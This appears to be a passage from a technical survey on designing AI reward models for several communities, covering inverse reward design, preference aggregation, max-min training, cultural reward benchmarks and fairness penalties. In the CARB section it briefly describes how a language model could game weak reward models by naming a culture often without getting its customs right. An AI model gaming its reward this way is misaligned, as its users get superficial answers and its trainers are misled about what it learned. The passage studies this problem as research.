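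| Who belongs to the community? | Partly value | Records of whom the agent's actions affect |
| How much unfairness is acceptable for the sake of peace? | Value | Evidence about the likely costs, which can't settle how much they matter |
| Does everyone affected have an equal claim to a hearing? | Value | None that would settle it |

Leibo and colleagues doubt that facts and values separate neatly, because communities also have norms about what counts as evidence. One community may trust experiments, while another trusts its elders. Leibo and colleagues still distinguish disagreements that better information might resolve from those between incompatible ways of life.

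If an investigation found that most of the agency workers' complaints in the warehouse were justified, managers who had thought the complaints were mistaken would have a reason to change the agent's reward. The finding would not give a reason to managers who believed that agency workers had no right to complain.

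## How can a reward be built for more than one community?

People who agree on which norms an agent should follow still have to put those norms into a reward. Researchers have proposed changing how the agent interprets the written reward, how developers combine raters' judgements, and what information the reward model receives about the user.

### Reading the reward as evidence

A designer writes a reward with particular surroundings in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in those surroundings. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. For a written reward w̃ and a possible true reward w,

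P(w̃ given w) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the average reward that the behaviour produced by the designer's reward w̃ in the training environment would earn if w were the true reward. β is the agent's estimate of the designer's skill, unlike the β in RLHF, which sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose a delivery robot's designer lives in a town without temple courtyards and never assigns them a value. Crossing one might be worth −10, 0 or +2 points. All three values lead to the same behaviour in the designer's town, so the robot can't tell from the written reward which is right and treats them as equally likely. In another town, crossing a courtyard would save time worth 3 points. A robot that takes the reward literally would cross. A robot that maximises the average over the three possibilities would also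 cross, because the average score is 3 − 8/3 ≈ +0.3. A robot that plans for the worst possibility would go round, because crossing could score 3 − 10 = −7.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning on grid maps. The training map had only dirt and grass around the target, but lava covered 5% of the test map and the designer had forgotten to penalise it. Robots using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no label for lava and had to work from 50 noisy measurements of each square. All the robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier's terrain labels, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

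The main weakness is that the robot also avoids good surprises. It would go round a courtyard where everyone welcomed visitors, unless it could ask someone first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be important. They also acknowledge that their model of designers' mistakes doesn't cover systematic bias, the kind that local customs produce. If the designer's own town has a poor neighbourhood and the written reward penalises entering it, the robot will infer that the designer intended the penalty and will avoid poor neighbourhoods elsewhere too.

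*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several environments. Designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the algorithm treats these rewards as evidence about a single true reward. A company could write one reward per town in the same way. But if two towns want opposite things in the same situation, no single reward fits both, and comparing their rewards shows only how the towns differ.

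### What one reward does to a 60–40 split

Suppose an assistant can correct a customer's mistake in three ways. Group X (60% of users) likes bluntness, and group Y (40%) prefers a hint. The table shows how much each group values each answer.

| Answer | Group X | Group Y | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Polite correction | 8 | 7 | 7.6 |
| Hint | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

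The polite correction has the highest average, but a standard reward model would score the blunt one highest. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The blunt correction's count is 60%, because 60% of raters prefer it to each alternative. The polite correction's count is 50%, the average of 40% against the blunt one and 60% against the hint. The hint's count is 40%.

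Social choice theorists, who study how to combine people's preferences, have long identified problems with this rule. Raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If group Y claims to prefer the polite correction to the hint, the polite correction's count rises to 70% and it wins, which gives group Y 7 points instead of none. Adding another answer can also change the winner, even if nobody ranks it first. If the developer adds a long lecture, which each group ranks just above its least favourite answer, the polite correction wins because everyone prefers it to the lecture. Its count rises to 67%, while the blunt correction stays at 60%.

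Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm to minorities with a chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority avoids a minor inconvenience, but some poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

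Collecting more comparisons would not solve this. If the polite correction were worth 1 point to group Y instead of 7, Y would still rank the three answers in the same order, so all the comparisons would stay the same. But the polite correction's average would fall to 5.2, and the blunt one would have the highest average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone.

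### Scoring the disagreement

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every answer, and training fits

P(rater prefers a to b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ suggests that something missing from the data affects people's judgement of the answer. Another version predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels. A developer can then train a language model on a low estimate of each answer's score, such as the level that it falls below only 1% of the time.

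Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, the public set of comparisons mentioned earlier. Raters had judged half of the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but the reward model was trained without information about which was which. The researchers checked how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

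| Reward model | Comparisons used | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, low estimate | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method also detected when the two sets were mixed. In the version with means and standard deviations, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% for the two sets combined.

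This test used two sets of instructions, not two communities. Communities raise a further difficulty, because the reward model can detect disagreement without identifying who disagrees or why. Training on the low estimate also makes the language model avoid anything that a small minority strongly dislikes. If 2% of raters object to any answer that treats a particular family politely, their objections could determine the low estimate for those answers.

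### Protecting the group that does worst

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use a separate reward for each group. They prove that the parameters of a single reward model must differ from those that fit group u by at least

ε(1 − η) / 4D.

Here η is the group's share of the comparisons, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is the limit on the size of the numbers that represent an answer. If ε and D are the same, the minimum mismatch is 1.5 times as large for a group that supplies 10% of the comparisons as for one that supplies 40%.

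Their method has two stages:

1. An algorithm called expectation–maximisation sorts the comparisons into groups without being told who belongs to which. It alternates between estimating which reward model best explains each rater's choices and refitting the reward models to those estimates.
2. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises the average reward of whichever group does worst, minus the usual KL penalty.

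The table applies three rules to the assistant, leaving out the KL penalty.

| Rule | What the assistant does | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Always blunt | 10 | 0 |
| Highest average | Always polite | 8 | 7 |
| Max-min | Polite 10 times in 11, otherwise a hint | 7.3 | 7.3 |

In an experiment with film reviews, most simulated raters wanted positive text and a minority wanted short text. GPT-2 trained on a single reward wrote very positive text but did not keep it short. Chakraborty and colleagues report that max-min training did better than existing methods with both GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B.

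A max-min rule compares one group's scores with another's, but preference comparisons determine only the gaps between scores within each group. Adding 5 points to all of group Y's scores changes none of its preferences, but the max-min policy would then use the blunt correction 44% of the time and never give a hint. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as equally good treatment for the two groups.

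The rule also does not account for a group's size or motives. A group that makes up 1% of the population can determine the policy if it fares worst, even if it fares badly only because it wants the assistant to insult people. *MPO* (2025) reports that balancing competing rewards makes max-min training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute. It proposes adjusting models after training instead. SCPO, a 2026 method, is meant to balance a reward model's preferences across the subcommunities of a culture.

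### Telling the reward model about the culture

If the assistant knew which group a customer belonged to, it could be blunt with group X and give hints to group Y, and both groups would get 10 points. Describing the group in a prompt usually failed to steer reward models in Elle's tests, so researchers have tried training the models to take culture into account.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CARB, a test with 8,576 questions about ten cultures, covering everyday knowledge, values, safety and language. For each question, the reward model must pick the best of four answers. Language models wrote the good answers using notes on the right culture and the bad ones using notes on the wrong culture. The best model tested, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. Questions about values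 were the hardest.

CARB scores also predicted how useful a reward model would be in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models, the CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in results on cultural tests. Scores on a test translated from English explained less than 10%.

To find out what the reward models were responding to, the researchers made one change to an answer at a time. They altered the cultural content, removed the name of the culture, switched the language or rephrased the sentences. A good reward model should react strongly to changes in cultural content and hardly at all to the others. The three best of the ten models did this. The other seven reacted more to the surface features, so a language model trained on their scores could earn reward by naming a culture often instead of getting its customs right.

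The Think-as-Locals method trains a language model to write criteria for a good answer in the relevant culture before it chooses between two answers. The model receives a reward of +1 for choosing the right answer or −1 for choosing the wrong one, plus a bonus that depends on how much the written criteria raised the probability of the right choice.

| Model | CARB score before | CARB score after |
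|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63.6% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.4% | 84.3% |

These scores come from the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese questions. Much of the improvement seems to come from the training data rather than the criteria. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a rival 7-billion-parameter judge on their data, its score rose from 54.6% to 75.5%, only 3.3 points below their own model of that size.

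CARB also treats Spanish as one culture and Arabic as another. A judge trained on such categories could learn that one form of address is correct in Spanish, although usage differs between Madrid and Mexico City.

### Norms that nobody states

Users rarely say which custom applies. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 1,636 norms from existing data sets and used language models to turn them into 4,192 everyday situations, set in 19 cultures, that hint at the norm without stating it. They then trained a reward model to predict which answers GPT-5.6 Sol, when shown the norm, would rate as more appropriate.

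At a farewell in a German workplace, the recorded norm is to open a gift on receiving it. CRISP gave a higher score to opening the gift in front of colleagues, while general reward models gave a higher score to thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private, which is polite but breaks the norm.

In one test, each reward model picked the answer it rated highest out of 16 answers to each question. On CultureForest, a set of questions made by other researchers, random choice scored 56.9 and CRISP's choices scored 60.2. All seven general reward models scored lower than random choice, including one with 70 billion parameters. The next table shows the results when Yuan and colleagues used the rewards to train Qwen3-4B with GRPO.

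| Reward used in training | NormCompass, out of 5 | CultureForest |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.27 | 56.2 |
| A general reward model, Skywork | 3.52 | 24.0 |
| CRISP | 3.69 | 57.6 |
| CRISP and a bonus for relying on the right norm | 3.86 | 60.3 |

The CultureForest results are better evidence than the NormCompass results, because NormCompass is the researchers' own test and uses the same judge that supplied the training ratings. CRISP barely changed the larger Qwen3-8B's score on CultureForest, and adding the bonus lowered it by 1.3 points. Yuan and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to answers in an invalid format. Formatting might also explain part of Skywork's much larger drop.

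CRISP's main weakness is that it counts an answer as appropriate if the answer follows the recorded norm. If the record included the clinic's custom of calling only male doctors "Doctor", an answer that followed that custom would get a high score. People within a culture also differ, and Yuan and colleagues warn against using the reward model to make assumptions about individuals from their cultural identity.

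### When the group should make no difference

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, address the opposite concern, that a reward model may react to a user's group when it shouldn't. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender and should have received the same advice. They used a popular reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score identical answers under both prompts.

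| Prompts compared | Average advantage | Comparisons with the advantage | Advantage for answers written to White or male prompts | Advantage for answers written to Black or female prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White over Black | 0.243 | 69.0% | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Male over female | 0.236 | 73.8% | 0.379 | 0.088 |

The same answer usually scored higher when the prompt mentioned a White person or a man. This average increase in score does not affect GRPO, because a bonus shared by every answer to a prompt cancels out.

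The difference between the last two columns affects training because an answer scores higher under the kind of prompt it was written for, by 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. The reward therefore encourages the language model to tailor its answers to race and gender even when neither matters. Ordinary GRPO made answers more helpful overall but also increased the differences between groups.

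The most successful of the four remedies Demir and colleagues tried works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt in a pair, such as one from a woman and one from a man.
2. A program rewrites each answer for the other person by swapping words such as "she" and "he".
3. The reward model scores the answers to the woman's prompt and the rewritten answers to the man's prompt, both under the woman's prompt. It then does the same under the man's prompt.
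4. Training adjusts the rewards to reduce the loss ½(gap₁² + gap₂²), where each gap is the difference between the two average scores under one prompt.

Suppose that under the woman's prompt, the answers written for women average 6 points and the rewritten answers for men average 5, a gap of 1. If the reward model added 2 points to everything under that prompt, the averages would be 8 and 7, and the gap would still be 1. Comparing the 6 with the men's average under their own prompt would mix differences between the answers with differences between the prompts.

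Another remedy compared the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice tests but poorly on longer answers. When asked about the role of a female change-management executive, a model trained this way made promoting gender inclusion part of the job, but for a male executive it wrote that gender doesn't matter.

Demir and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and had three other language models judge the results. Their preferred method scored best overall for treating the groups alike, and its helpfulness reward stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO. But every method left the model less even-handed than it was before reinforcement learning. Agreement among the judges was only fair after correcting for chance. The word-swapping program doesn't swap names, so it can't remove every clue to a person's group.

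A different approach corrects the reward model itself. Demir and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Choi and colleagues that trains reward models under fairness constraints and limits how much fairness the resulting language model can lose.

### Which differences are legitimate

Cultural reward models pay a language model to change its answer with the user's community, while counterfactual invariance penalises some of the same changes. Both can apply to forms of address. Suppose that a clinic's assistant uses "Doctor" for a share p₁ of male doctors and a share p₂ of female doctors. The staff approve of "Doctor" for men and first names for women, so the approval the assistant earns is

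p₁ + (1 − p₂) = 1 + d, where d = p₁ − p₂.

Now add a penalty of cd² for treating the two groups differently. For c of at least 0.5, the total is highest when

d = 1 / (2c).

With a penalty strength of c = 1, the assistant uses the title 50 percentage points more often for men than for women. With c = 5, the difference is 10 points. Raising c further keeps shrinking the difference but never removes it.

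The calculation is the same for the two towns whose patients expect different forms of address. Let p₁ be how often the assistant uses titles in the town that expects them, and p₂ how often it uses them in the town that prefers first names. Approval is again 1 + d, and c = 5 again leaves a difference of 10 points. But here the penalty removes most of a difference that patients in both towns want. The equation doesn't distinguish legitimate differences from illegitimate ones, so a person has to decide where to apply the penalty.

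Demir and colleagues made this decision by labelling pairs of prompts.

| Should the answer depend on race or gender? | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | 1,737 | Cooking instructions for a Black or White user |
| Yes | 379 | Notable female or male film-makers |
| Either is acceptable | 466 | Advice before a blind date |

The answer should differ if, for example, the person's group changes a medical risk or the request is for a list of people from that group. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on pairs labelled "No", pairs labelled "Yes" and prompts that didn't concern a person, but applied the invariance method only to the "No" pairs. The judges rated its answers more highly than ordinary GRPO's, whether or not the group mattered. But on a multiple-choice test, the model gave fewer correct answers to questions that required different treatment. Teaching it to ignore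 race and gender in some prompts seems to have made it ignore them where they mattered.

Culture and demographic group are hard to separate. A user who writes in African American Language may want a reply in the same dialect, but should get financial advice as good as anyone else's. A cultural reward that responds to the dialect could change both the style of the reply and the quality of the advice, and a penalty on every difference would discourage both changes. A developer would have to score the style separately from the advice.

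Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels involve contestable moral judgements. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels under a policy that the researchers developed with experts, and another community's experts might have written a different one. For example, local norms differ on whether advice before a blind date should depend on gender.
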